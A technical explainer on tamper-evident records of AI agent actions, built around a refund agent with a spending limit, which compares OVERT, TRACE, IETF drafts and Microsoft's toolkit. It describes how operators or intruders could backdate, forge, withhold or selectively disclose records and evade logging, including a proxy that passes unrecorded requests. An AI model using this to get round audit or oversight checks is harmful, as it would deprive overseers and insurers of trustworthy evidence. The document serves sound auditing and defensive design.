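| Parse | Reads the record and confirms that it has every required field once | The limit appears twice, as $400 and $500 | The file isn't a valid record, whatever happened to the money |
| Canonical form | Rebuilds the agreed bytes and hashes them | The hash differs from the one in the record | Someone changed the content, or two programs encode it differently |
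| Signature and key status | Checks the signature and whether the retailer's key was valid at the time | The signature doesn't match, or the retailer had already reported the key stolen | Nothing shows that the retailer issued this record |
| Chain position | Compares the record with numbers 51,376 and 51,378 | Two different records have the number 51,377 | If both signatures are valid, the retailer's key has signed two histories |
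| Log receipt | Recomputes the log's root and checks the service's signature | The root doesn't match, or the insurer doesn't accept the service | Registration is unproven, though the record may be genuine |
| Time | Compares the record's date with a date from outside the retailer | The record is dated 14 March, but the earliest outside date is 2 June | The retailer could have written the record in June |
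| Provenance | Matches the proxy and policy files with the signed release manifest | The retailer supplies a proxy program with a different digest | The insurer doesn't have the program that the record refers to |
| Attestation result | Confirms that the signing key belongs to the reviewed program on an accepted machine | The measurement belongs to an unknown program | Unreviewed code may have written the verdict |
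| Policy match | Applies version 12 of the policy to the $480 refund | Version 12 has a $400 limit, but the verdict is "allowed" | The limit check was faulty, or a different policy ran |
| Coverage | Compares the coverage statement with the payment company's list | The payment company lists 84,211 refunds and the retailer has 84,210 records | At least one refund is missing, but this record may still be sound |

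A failed check should count only against the thing that failed, and Toraman makes this a general rule. A log receipt from an unknown service is useless, but it doesn't show that the refund record is forged. If verifiers broke this rule, anyone could discredit a genuine record by sending a defective file along with it.

A verifier also needs more possible results than pass and fail. Cardillo's verifier returns true or false for each of its seven checks, and it automatically passes the content check for any event whose content the operator has withheld. The retailer could therefore withhold the part that contains the limit and still pass all seven. Toraman distinguishes four situations: the issuer made no claim, the verifier received no acceptable evidence, the question doesn't apply, and the evidence is inconclusive. The insurer's software should report a withheld limit as missing evidence,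 not as a pass.

An unclear specification can also cause a signature check to fail. Version 0.2 of Cardillo's format adds a field that links a record to the bundle it came in. The draft contradicts itself about whether the signed data includes this field, so two programmers could each follow the draft and disagree about whether the same record's signature is valid.

Whether the key was valid depends on when the retailer used it. If a thief stole the retailer's signing key on 1 May, a record dated 14 March could be genuine, or the thief could have backdated it. The insurer can accept the signature if an outside date shows that the record existed in March. The software should therefore check the time before it decides whether the key was valid.

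Toraman's chain check requires the retailer to present every record, starting with the first. To check record 51,377, the insurer would have to receive more than 51,000 records about other customers. That is reasonable for a regulator reviewing the whole log, but for one refund, the neighbouring records and the log receipt are better. Two records with the same number don't always indicate fraud, since the retailer's software may have sent one record twice. Identical bytes suggest a harmless copy, but the chain still fails under Toraman's rules.

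Steele and colleagues have the verifier calculate the root from the statement and the inclusion proof, and only then check the signature over that root. If the verifier accepted a root supplied with the log receipt, it might verify a genuine signature that had nothing to do with the refund. The verifier also has to remove the log receipt before hashing the statement, because the service registered the statement without it. If the retailer registered a batch, the verifier must first calculate the batch's root from the refund record.

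A SCITT log receipt doesn't have to contain a date, and any date it does contain may be much later than the registration because the service can issue a new receipt for an old statement. A dated witness signature from March or a separate timestamp is better evidence for the outside date. A difference of a few minutes between the outside date and the record's own time is normal when the retailer registers records in batches.

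The first six checks need little more than the record, its neighbours, the log receipt and the public keys. The other four depend on the retailer's files and on someone who has reviewed them. The November version of Mih's draft similarly defines two classes of verifier and reserves the checks that need a manifest for one of them. An insurer that stops after the time check can conclude that the retailer committed itself in March to this account, including the $500 limit, which is probably enough for a $480 claim.

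### A valid record of a wrong refund

Suppose the retailer recorded both refunds to the camera customer, so its log and the payment company's list each contain 84,211 refunds. The $480 refund passes all ten of the insurer's checks. The retailer registered the record within minutes, and the reviewed proxy compared $480 with the $500 limit before it released the payment.

But the customer never bought a camera. A fraudster had planted a fake order in the retailer's database, and the agent found it there at 10:31. The proxy accurately recorded a refund that the retailer should never have made. Cardillo warns that a valid record doesn't establish that a tool's reply was true or that a policy decision was right.

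The insurer should probably pay, because the record is good evidence that the $500 limit was in force. The record of the order lookup is also useful because, if the retailer kept the database's reply, its digest will show that the false order was already there at 10:31. An investigator can then look for whoever entered it before that time.

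## Protect private content and keep records checkable for years

The refund record holds only a digest of the database's reply to the order lookup, because the reply contains a customer's name and address. Many parties may handle a record, including a log keeper, an insurer and a court, and nobody can remove an entry from an append-only log. Most of the proposals therefore put a digest in the record and keep the content elsewhere, and OVERT requires the content to stay with the operator. A digest is also much smaller than a long conversation.

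### Why a plain digest can leak

A digest hides its input only if nobody can guess the input. Suppose the record holds the SHA-256 digest of this request:

```
{"amount":48000,"currency":"USD"}
```

The agent can refund anything from one cent to $500, so there are only 50,000 possible amounts. Anyone with the digest can hash all 50,000 possible requests and find the match, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. The format the attacker needs is public in an open standard. Adding a customer number to the request adds little protection, because a million customers make 50 billion combinations and a good graphics card can test several billion a second.

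*The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, uses a plain SHA-256 digest of the tool's arguments. Sirkkavaara warns that an attacker could guess predictable arguments, and recommends but doesn't require adding something unpredictable, such as a random number for each call. In *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents*, Gomes Marques (2026) proposes a format that puts the content's size next to its digest and allows a preview of the text. The preview could reveal what the digest was supposed to hide. The size also helps an attacker. The request above is 33 bytes long, so its amount must have five digits, which means a refund of at least $100.

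### Add a secret salt

The remedy is to hash the content *m* together with a random value *s*, called a *salt*:

*c* = H(*s*, *m*)

If the salt is 32 random bytes, an attacker has to guess it as well as the amount, which is infeasible. Websites usually store password salts beside the hashes, but the retailer must keep this salt secret until it wants to open the record. It then gives the insurer *s* and *m*, and the insurer recomputes *c*. The retailer can't claim that the amount was $430, because it would need a second input with the same hash.

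A *keyed hash*, such as HMAC, uses one secret key for many records. The retailer stores only that key, but identical refund requests produce identical hashes, so a reader can see which requests match. An insurer that receives the key to open one record can also test guesses against all the others. Using a separate random salt for each record avoids both problems, and the salts for all 84,210 refund requests in March take only 2.7 megabytes.

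To open a record years later, the retailer needs the salt, the exact bytes of the content, and the names of the hash function and canonical form. A dishonest retailer might pretend to have lost the salt of an awkward record, so the insurance policy should treat any record the retailer can't open as missing.

Salting complicates the earlier recommendation that the retailer and the payment company each hash the refund request to link their records. Both need the same salt, so the retailer has to send it with the request. Sirkkavaara's random number is sent this way because it is part of the arguments. The hash that the retailer registers with an outside log also needs a salt, since someone who knows the customer might guess everything else in the record.

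### Show some fields and withhold others

A regulator reviewing refund limits needs amounts and verdicts, but not customers' names. With *selective disclosure*, the retailer can reveal part of a record without invalidating its signature. In the IETF's SD-JWT format, the retailer hashes each field's name and value with a separate salt, then signs the list of digests. For the amount, the limit and the verdict, it gives the regulator the salt, field name and value. The regulator hashes each set and looks for the result in the signed list. The customer's name stays hidden because the retailer doesn't reveal its salt. If all the fields shared one salt, revealing the amount would let the regulator check guesses at the customer's name against the digests.

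The same method works for the messages in a conversation, but it lets an operator quote selectively. Suppose the customer admits in the seventh message that they never owned a camera, and the retailer shows the insurer only the first six. If the signed list numbers the messages, the insurer can see that a seventh exists and ask for it. A standard should also name the fields that an operator may never withhold from a relying party. For refunds, these would include the amount, the limit and the verdict.

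### Encrypted copies and metadata

The retailer could keep the content behind a digest from disappearing by depositing an encrypted copy with an outside custodian. The retailer would encrypt the database's reply with a fresh key, then encrypt that key separately for the insurer and the regulator. This would prevent the retailer from claiming to have lost the reply, without letting the custodian read it.

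Even when the text is encrypted, the record needs a salted digest of the original. With some common encryption methods, including AES-GCM, a sender can craft one encrypted file that decrypts without error to two different texts under two different keys. Checking the decrypted text against the digest shows whether it is the text that was recorded.

Encrypted content should also stay out of public logs. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A custodian can delete its own copy, but nobody can recall the copies that strangers have made of a public log.

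Neither hashing nor encryption hides the pattern of events. If every record gives the camera customer the same pseudonym, a neighbour who knows about one refund can find the pseudonym in that record and use it to find the second refund. The retailer should instead use a fresh random identifier in each record and keep the list that links the identifiers to customers. It can also pad encrypted content to a few standard lengths, so the size doesn't show which stock reply the agent sent.

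### Erase content without breaking the log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many situations. It makes exceptions for legal claims and for duties under EU or national law, so the retailer can probably keep the records of the disputed refund. But most of the customers from March have no dispute, and some may ask the retailer to erase their data.

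The retailer can prepare for this by building its hash chain from salted digests instead of the records themselves. If *r*ᵢ is a record and *s*ᵢ its salt, then

*c*ᵢ = H(*s*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ) and *h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

To erase record *i*, the retailer deletes *r*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ but keeps *c*ᵢ. Anyone can still check the rest of the chain, and Merkle proofs for other customers' records still work. Without the salt, no one can use the remaining 32 bytes to test guesses about the record. The retailer shouldn't derive its salts from a master key to save space, because anyone with that key could recreate a deleted salt.

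The retailer can make encrypted data unreadable, even in backups, by destroying every copy of the key, including the insurer's. The data stays unreadable only until someone can break the encryption.

European data-protection authorities have addressed this mainly in guidance on blockchains, which raise the same problem. The French authority, CNIL, wrote in 2018 that deleting the content and the secret behind a keyed hash comes closer to the effects of erasure, but did not call it equivalent to erasure. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was stricter in its draft guidelines of April 2025. It considers that hashed or encrypted personal data generally remain personal data, and that technical impossibility is no excuse for failing to comply. If a chain was not designed to allow deletion, its operators may have to delete all of it.

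The EU's Court of Justice took a less strict view in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025, holding that pseudonymised data aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying the person. On that reasoning, a transparency service that holds only *c*ᵢ may hold no personal data, even while the retailer does. Deleting the record and its salt is therefore the best design available, but the retailer shouldn't promise customers that every regulator will accept it as complete erasure.

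A company can also destroy evidence on the pretext of erasing personal data. For each deletion, the retailer should log a signed entry that gives the deleted record's number, the date and the legal ground, but not the customer's name. If the retailer erased the records of twenty large refunds the day after the insurer's letter arrived, the log would show that.

Gomes Marques forbids operators from discarding content during the retention period, by default about five or six years depending on the law. Before adopting this rule, a retailer with European customers should check that a law obliges it to keep the content. A technical profile can't override the GDPR's right to erasure, and a retention duty that exists only under US law isn't one of the exceptions to that right.

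### Signatures that outlast their keys

The certificate that ties a signing key to the retailer may expire after a year or two, but a dispute may last much longer. The signature still verifies after the certificate expires, but the certificate authority no longer vouches for the key. The retailer should therefore archive the certificate with the record, along with evidence that nobody had revoked it when the record was signed. Gomes Marques requires operators that publish their keys online to keep revoked keys there so that verifiers can still check older records. The revocation notice should also give the earliest time the key may have been stolen, which could be weeks before anyone reported the theft.

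If a signing key is stolen, an outside timestamp can separate records signed before the theft from those signed after it, but only if the timestamp covers the signature. In Sirkkavaara's format, the timestamp covers only the signed content. A dishonest employee could have a false, unsigned refund record timestamped in March, steal the key in May and then sign the record, which would look like a genuine one from March. Gomes Marques prevents this by timestamping the content and signature together.

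### Renew evidence before an algorithm weakens

A timestamp is also signed, so it ages in the same way. RFC 4998, an IETF standard from 2007 for long-term archives, solves this by adding new timestamps that cover the old ones.

If the timestamp's signature is at risk, the archive hashes the old timestamp and asks an authority to timestamp the hash using a stronger algorithm. The new timestamp proves that the old one existed while it was still hard to forge. The archive doesn't have to access the records, and with a Merkle tree, one new timestamp can cover millions of old ones.

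If the hash function is weakening, the archive has to go back to the content. For each document *d* with existing timestamps *T*, it uses a new hash function H′ to compute

H′(H′(*d*), H′(*T*))

The retailer then builds a new Merkle tree from these values and has the root timestamped. Rehashing only the old digests would not be enough, because a forger who had prepared two documents with the same old digest could still swap them. The retailer must therefore keep the content of every record it may need to prove. Both kinds of renewal must happen before the old algorithm fails, because afterwards a forger could create evidence that looks old.

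| Event | What remains good evidence | What the retailer must have done beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The signing certificate expires | Signatures made while it was valid | Archived the certificate and had the signatures timestamped |
| A thief takes the signing key | Signatures with an outside timestamp from before the theft | Had content and signature timestamped together |
| The signature algorithm fails | Signatures with an earlier timestamp that doesn't rely on that algorithm | Renewed the timestamps with a different algorithm |
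| The hash function fails | Records that the archive rehashed in time | Kept the content and the old timestamps |

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Renewal became a more immediate concern on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in part of the cryptography used to secure the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so removing them requires changing the algorithm. The companies named no algorithm, are withholding their methods, and see no immediate threat to the public. They said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers, and that both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other US agencies had reported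 discoveries that affect "some cryptography currently in use" but pose no immediate and widespread threat.

Outsiders disagree about which algorithms are affected. The NSA told organisations to look for several algorithms in their systems, including EdDSA (the family that includes Ed25519) and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, infers that 256-bit curves such as Ed25519 and P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and long RSA keys. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so leaving out Ed25519 doesn't mean it is insecure.

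Gomes Marques requires every implementation to support Ed25519, and the default signature in Sirkkavaara's format uses P-256. If Valsorda is right, an attacker with enough computing power could work out the retailer's private key from its public key, which every verifier has, and sign backdated records. Every other operator's key would be exposed at the same time. Nobody is likely to mount an expensive attack over $480, but the key of a transparency service or timestamp authority protects millions of records, so those keys should be changed first.

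The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, and someone else may have made them earlier, so the insurer can't reliably tell from what date it should distrust an elliptic-curve signature that has no other support. The retailer's safest course is to renew its evidence now. It can build one Merkle tree over its existing records, signatures and timestamps, sign the root with a post-quantum algorithm and have it timestamped.

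Some evidence would survive a failure of elliptic curves. A hash that the insurer saved in March can be checked without a signature. OpenTimestamps uses hashing to link data to a Bitcoin block, which supplies the date. Gomes Marques accepts either OpenTimestamps or a signed timestamp and recommends using both, which is sensible because they depend on different mathematics. Hardware attestation is harder to fix because the chip maker chooses the algorithm. Intel's TDX reports have used P-256 signatures, which rely on elliptic curves, so the retailer should include its stored reports in the renewal.

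### Let the format change algorithms

Replacing Ed25519 with one fixed post-quantum algorithm would only postpone the problem. The obvious candidate is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised as FIPS 204. It relies on mathematical structures called lattices, and in late November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattices of this type. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, breaking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack has an advantage only at sizes much larger than those in the standards. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and newer schemes can fail quickly. Anthropic's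 *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, before anyone had put it into production.

Ryan advises users of ML-DSA to change nothing yet, but to prepare for a later change of key size or algorithm. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA's advisory similarly emphasised ease of replacing an algorithm as much as the algorithm's strength.

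A record format should include a field for the signature algorithm's name, and the signature should cover that field, as it does in Sirkkavaara's format, so that nobody can relabel a record. The verifier also needs its own dated list of accepted algorithms. Otherwise an attacker who had broken Ed25519 could label a forgery "Ed25519". The list might allow Ed25519 only on records with an outside timestamp from before a certain day.

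CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. A record signed with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA stays safe as long as one of them remains unbroken, provided the verifier requires both signatures. The signed content should list the record's signatures, or an attacker could remove the stronger one. Sirkkavaara and Gomes Marques both allow ML-DSA, but their JSON formats hold only one signature at a time. Both also use SHA-256 throughout, so replacing the hash function would require a new version of either format.

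### The size of post-quantum signatures

ML-DSA signatures are much larger than Ed25519 signatures. The table gives the sizes from FIPS 204 and the daily total for an operator that signs ten million records a day.

| Algorithm | Public key | Signature | Signatures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 0.64 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 24.2 GB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 33.1 GB |
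| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 46.3 GB |

Over a year, ML-DSA-44 signatures would take 8.8 terabytes, compared with 0.23 terabytes for Ed25519. CIRG recommends the highest security level an application can support, which would nearly double the ML-DSA-44 figure. Sirkkavaara writes signatures in hexadecimal, which doubles their size, so ML-DSA-65 would take 66 gigabytes a day. Storage is not a problem for the retailer, because ML-DSA-44 signatures for all of March's refund requests would fit in 204 megabytes.

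A large operator can save most of this space by signing batches. If it builds a Merkle tree over every 1,000 records and signs only the root, it needs 10,000 signatures a day, which take 24.2 MB with ML-DSA-44. Each record also needs an inclusion proof of up to ten hashes, or 320 bytes. Storing all the proofs would take 3.2 GB a day, but the operator can recompute them from the records' hashes when someone asks. An insurer checking one refund receives the root's signature and the proof, which total 2,740 bytes, compared with 2,420 for a signature on the record itself.

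At ten million records a day, a batch of 1,000 takes about nine seconds to fill, and its records have no signature until then. The operator can close that gap by signing each record immediately with Ed25519 and each batch's root with ML-DSA. Together, the signatures take up about 0.66 GB a day, 4% more than Ed25519 alone. If Ed25519 is later broken, the ML-DSA signature on the root still shows that the operator committed to every record in the batch.

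## Compare the standards proposed so far

A retailer that wants checkable refund records would probably rather adopt a published format than design its own. The proposals of 2026 differ most in whom the insurer has to trust. The insurer has to trust an outside firm that countersigns records under OVERT, and mainly the maker of the processor under TRACE. Most IETF drafts rely on the operator's signature, often backed by an outside log. Microsoft offers working software with specifications for its parts.

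### OVERT

GLACIS, a company that sells control software for AI systems, published OVERT 1.0, the broadest of the proposals, on 25 March 2026. *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* sets requirements for signed records and for the controls they describe, such as tool permissions, human approval and delegation between agents. GLACIS's *The OVERT standard for AI governance evidence* groups the controls into six domains: govern, identify, protect, attest, measure and respond. An operator that claims conformance must state which controls it enforced, which it only recorded and which it did not enforce. The insurer could therefore see whether the retailer had left spending limits out of its claim.

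Under "measure", OVERT requires the retailer to give a sample size and a confidence interval with every safety claim, including the claim that its agent respects the limit. Suppose an assessor checks 300 random refunds from March and finds no wrong verdicts. The Clopper–Pearson exact method gives a 95% interval for the error rate from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/300), or about 1.2%. The upper end of that interval corresponds to about a thousand wrong verdicts among 84,210 refunds.

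Version 1.1 followed on 11 June. According to GLACIS's *An open receipt format for runtime assurance proof* (2026), this version moved the comparisons with laws and other frameworks into a separate volume. It also added binding rules for retrieving evidence that the operator stores locally and for exchanging attestations between organisations over the web. In the refund case, the conversation stays on the retailer's systems, so without the retrieval rules an insurer would need a different procedure for each retailer.

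OVERT gives the job of vouching for records to an *independent attestation provider* (IAP), and the job of examining a conformance claim to a separate assessor. Vaara's *Adaptive AI Agent Execution Layer* shows how a record reaches the IAP. Vaara, an open-source project that shares its name with Sirkkavaara's IETF draft, implements OVERT 1.0 separately from GLACIS. Its proxy would handle the refund like this:

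1. The proxy, which OVERT calls the *arbiter*, decides whether the agent may make the tool call.
2. It computes a keyed hash of the request and puts it in a record with nine fixed fields. Others hold a counter, an identifier for the running proxy, and a short description of the decision.
3. It signs the record, which at this stage is only "provisional".
4. The IAP countersigns the record and enters it in a transparency log.

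The insurer would find several gaps in such a record. Vaara's description of the decision gives the tool and the verdict but not the content of the request, so the $480 appears only inside the keyed hash. To let the insurer check that amount, the retailer has to reveal the key. In Vaara's instructions the whole proxy uses one key, so the insurer could then test guesses about every other refund. The record also identifies the program, but in Vaara's example the software derives this identity from a version label and a policy hash that the caller supplies. A retailer could remove the limit check and still supply the same two values.

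Vaara's proxy also lets a request through when it fails to write the OVERT record. Its developers chose this so that attestation problems would not block legitimate traffic, and the counter is supposed to make gaps detectable. For refunds, the retailer should instead have the proxy block any request it can't record.

GLACIS's sample record for version 1.1 comes from a medical note-taking system. It contains digests of the input, the output, the program and the model's context. It also records that the software evaluated 14 rules, none of which was triggered, and that the result was "allow". It doesn't identify the rules, and it has no field for an amount or a limit. GLACIS plans for industry profiles to add fields, so a retail profile could include an amount and a limit.

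The sample has two signatures, one by the operator and one by a "witness". This witness countersigns a single record, whereas the witnesses of a transparency log countersign the state of the whole log. The sample's `epoch_token`, read as milliseconds since 1970, is exactly 24 hours earlier than its timestamp. The data are only a demonstration, and the token may have another meaning, but checking only the signatures would not reveal the discrepancy.

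### One standard, two encodings

Vaara writes its OVERT records in CBOR, while GLACIS's *AI attestation, explained* describes signatures over canonical JSON. An insurer with a verifier for one format could not read records in the other. OVERT permits such differences through *protocol profiles*, which specify details such as the encoding and algorithms. GLACIS's *Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (2026) requires each deployment to use exactly one registered profile, and bars operators' self-declared profiles from the two highest conformance levels. An insurance policy that requires OVERT records should therefore specify the version and the profile.

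### What OVERT's assurance levels mean

OVERT grades evidence on four Attestation Assurance Levels (AAL). The table applies the definitions in GLACIS's *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment* to the refund.

| Level | Requirement | What the retailer would have |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The operator declares its controls | A statement that refunds have a $500 limit |
| AAL-2 | The controls run on live requests | A working limit check, with signed records optional |
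| AAL-3 | The operator keeps signed, chained records, and controls the notary that signs them | Records that expose later edits to anyone who saved an earlier hash |
| AAL-4 | The notary and the assessor are both independent of the operator | Records from an outside notary, and an outside examination of the claim |

GLACIS calls AAL-1 "self-attestation", but *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* includes the principle "Self-attestation is not compliant". The most likely explanation is that the levels grade all evidence, including evidence too weak to support a claim of conformance. AAL-1 would then resemble SLSA's Level 0.

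That explanation resolves only part of the conflict. The same principle requires whoever attests to be structurally independent of the operator, but at AAL-3 the operator controls the notary, so only AAL-4 would satisfy a literal reading. GLACIS reads the principle more loosely. Its *OVERT-as-Code* uses the principle to separate GLACIS's open tools, which a company uses to write and test its policy, from the runtime product that enforces the policy and signs records. But the operator controls that product's notary too.

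AAL-4 also has two descriptions. When OVERT launched, GLACIS's chief executive called AAL-4 "hardware-rooted" in *We Couldn't Ship Our Own AI* (Braidwood, 2026). GLACIS's level requirements mention independence but not hardware, and GLACIS treats hardware attestation as a separate, complementary kind of evidence, so independence is the better-supported reading. An AAL-4 record could come from an ordinary server, where the outside notary signs whatever the retailer's software sends it. The insurer would then depend on the assessor to establish that the limit check ran. An insurer that wants hardware attestation should ask for it by name.

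GLACIS rates its own runtime product "Level 1 Core / AAL-3" because a single notary under the operator's control signs the records. It describes AAL-4 as the level regulators and insurers can rely on, so by GLACIS's scale, the retailer's insurer should want more than the product alone provides.

OVERT has two scales, one for conformance and one for assurance, as the phrase "Level 1 Core / AAL-3" shows. In a contract, "OVERT Level 3" could refer to either scale, so the contract should give the level's full name and quote its definition.

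### TRACE

TRACE addresses the question that an outside notary can't answer by itself, which is whether the reviewed program produced the record. It binds the policy, the software and the tools to a hardware attestation. *TRACE* includes a sample record for a payments agent, in the EAT format for attestation claims:

| Field | Sample value | What the insurer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_profile` | TRACE, version 0.1 | Choose the right rules for reading the record |
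| `iat` | 1750676142 | Read the time of issue, in seconds since 1970 |
| `subject` | A SPIFFE address for the agent | Identify the agent, if it trusts whoever issued the address |
| `model` | Provider, name, version, weights digest | Ask the provider to confirm them |
| `runtime` | AMD SEV-SNP, a measurement, an address at AMD | Compare the measurement with a program that its reviewer has read |
| `policy` | A digest, version 1.2.0, mode "enforce" | Match the policy file, and see that the mode was not just observation |
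| `data_class` | "confidential" | Very little, because this is a label that somebody assigned |
| `tool_transcript` | One hash and a count of three calls | Check a transcript that the retailer hands over |
| `build_provenance` | SLSA level, builder, digest | Ask for the full provenance |
| `appraisal` | "affirming", with the verifier's address | Learn who judged the hardware evidence, and with what result |
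| `transparency` | An address in TRACE's public registry | Look for the registration |
| `cnf` | A P-256 public key | Check that whoever presents the record holds the matching private key |

For the refund, the $500 limit would be in the policy file and the $480 in the transcript. The retailer has to keep both, since the record contains only their digests. The sample also has no verdicts for individual tool calls. If the agent tried a $900 refund, was refused and then issued one for $480, the record would show only a single hash covering both attempts.

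The sample record doesn't contain enough to verify the measurement. It includes the measurement and a verifier's verdict but not the chip's signed report, so an insurer that doesn't trust the verifier would have to get that report from the retailer. The AMD address leads to the company's service for chip certificates, which help check the chip's signature but can't show whether the measured program enforces a limit.

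The sample's time of issue works out as 23 June 2025, 10:55:42 UTC, but its registry address contains a time on 23 June 2026. This mismatch is harmless in an illustration, where the hashes are also shortened. In a real record, it would mean that somebody registered the evidence a year late or that a clock was wrong, so a verifier should compare the two dates.

### What TRACE builds on, and where it stops

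TRACE's designers took most of its parts from existing standards. The roles come from RATS, the envelope from EAT, the build information from SLSA, and the model for registration from SCITT. The agent's address comes from SPIFFE, a standard for giving programs verifiable identities. The tool transcript comes from MCP or from A2A, a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents. The verdict "affirming" follows *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Hardjono, Fossati and Scarlata, 2026), which defines common results so that a relying party can apply the same rules to different kinds of hardware.

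Reuse means the insurer doesn't need a new tool for every field. It also leaves TRACE exposed to changes in the work by Hardjono and colleagues, which is still an IETF draft.

Version 0.1 of TRACE supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, and its developers plan to add a general option for protected graphics processors in version 0.2. They also list a platform called "opaque", which users must explicitly enable after contacting the maintainers. The company OPAQUE originated TRACE, so an insurer should ask what evidence supports the "opaque" platform value before accepting it. The reference implementation, Confidential MCP Runtime, enforces policy at the point that tool calls pass through, which is also the best place to check the retailer's limit.

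The developers call version 0.1 a preview and warn that they may make breaking changes before version 1.0. The specification has since moved to the Linux Foundation. TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, is contributing post-quantum cryptography and will test TRACE in its own systems (TII, 2026). That work is urgent because the sample uses a P-256 key, which relies on elliptic curves, and these have been in doubt since December.

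*Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports several limits that the project documents. TRACE does not defend a TEE against *side-channel attacks*, which extract secrets from signals such as timing or power use. This exclusion is serious because an attacker who extracted a signing key this way could sign false refund records that pass every check. TRACE also leaves out the model's internal reasoning, which would be weak evidence anyway. A TRACE record cannot prove that a decision was correct, safe or lawful.

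The sample has no sequence number and no link to an earlier record. The count of tool calls would reveal a shortened transcript, but nothing in the records would show the insurer that another conversation's record was missing. The retailer would have to add numbering or compare its records with the payment company's list.

### The IETF drafts

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, which does not endorse individual drafts. Under the standard notice for these documents, included in IETF's *RATS for TWI* (2025), a draft is valid for at most six months and should be cited only as "work in progress". A retailer that adopts a draft should therefore put the exact revision number in every record and keep a copy of the text. Several of the drafts changed in the second half of 2026, including Mih's in November.

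Emirdag and Toraman both build on SCITT. Emirdag's draft defines the record itself and requires a custodian independent of the operator. Toraman's wraps a record that is already signed in a SCITT statement. This approach suits a retailer whose agent software already signs records, because the retailer can add registration without changing that software. Emirdag's draft is the better starting point for a company that has no such records yet, provided it adds plain fields for the amount and the limit.

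A simpler design records one decision in one small signed file. Chueayen's draft does this for a gateway's decision on a request to a model. Farley's draft defines a general signed envelope for decisions between machines, which other drafts can extend. The insurer can check such a file offline with only the signer's public key. But a signature alone doesn't stop the retailer from signing a replacement before an outsider has a copy. Gomes Marques addresses this by adding outside timestamps and retention rules.

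The draft on agent conversations covers the whole exchange. Its February version, IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), uses a signature format that SCITT services can accept directly, and its data definitions also fit inside hardware-attestation evidence. The retailer could therefore submit a signed conversation to a log, or have an attested program include it in its evidence, without converting it first.

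The VAP (Verifiable AI Provenance) framework sets common rules for hash chains, signatures and outside anchoring, and leaves the details of a field such as legal work to separate profiles. Its most useful idea for refunds is a rule about totals. Every attempt that the system logs must end in exactly one logged outcome:

attempts = completed + refused + failed

If the agent logged 2,800 attempts in a day, with 2,790 refunds, 8 refusals and 1 error, an auditor would know that one outcome was missing. Comparing the totals catches crashes and deletions that remove only one of the two records. The totals still match if the retailer's software logs neither the attempt nor the outcome, so the auditor also needs the payment company's list of refunds.

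### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) is software that a retailer can install, with specifications for individual parts such as the audit log. One specification, *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination*, covers how agents identify each other, limit what they delegate and calculate a "trust score". Every programming-language version of the toolkit must follow this specification. A trust score may help an agent choose a partner, but it is a rating produced by the software and gives the insurer no evidence about a particular refund.

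Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* grades installations and matches the grades to laws and industry rules. For human oversight, it specifies the Standard level and a real approval process connected to the toolkit's decisions to defer an action or seek further approval. The retailer could use this to send a $900 refund to a manager for approval. The Advanced level adds keys stored in hardware and stricter separation of running code. An installation that needs evidence that outsiders can check offline should reach "Advanced + TRACE". Microsoft relies on TRACE for this evidence, which its own audit log can't provide.

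The two projects also share a designer. According to Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0 Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity*, Imran Siddique created AGT at Microsoft before joining OPAQUE, whose product builds on the toolkit. This probably makes the projects easier to combine, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence of a clear specification than agreement between teams that had never worked together.

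### The proposals side by side

The table shows what each proposal offers if the operator follows it fully. "Against whom" refers to the dishonest party whose false record the insurer might be able to detect.

| Proposal | What it can prove | Against whom | Who signs | How omissions show | Hardware needed | Implementations | Test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVERT | Which verdict the controls gave | Intruders at AAL-3, and the operator at AAL-4 | Operator and notary | Gaps in a counter or chain | None, on GLACIS's fuller definition | GLACIS and Vaara | Required by the standard, according to GLACIS |
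| TRACE 0.1 | Which code and policy ran | An operator without control of the machine | A key rooted in hardware attestation | A count of tool calls, but no link between records in the sample | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP or Nvidia H100 | Confidential MCP Runtime | A schema and sample records |
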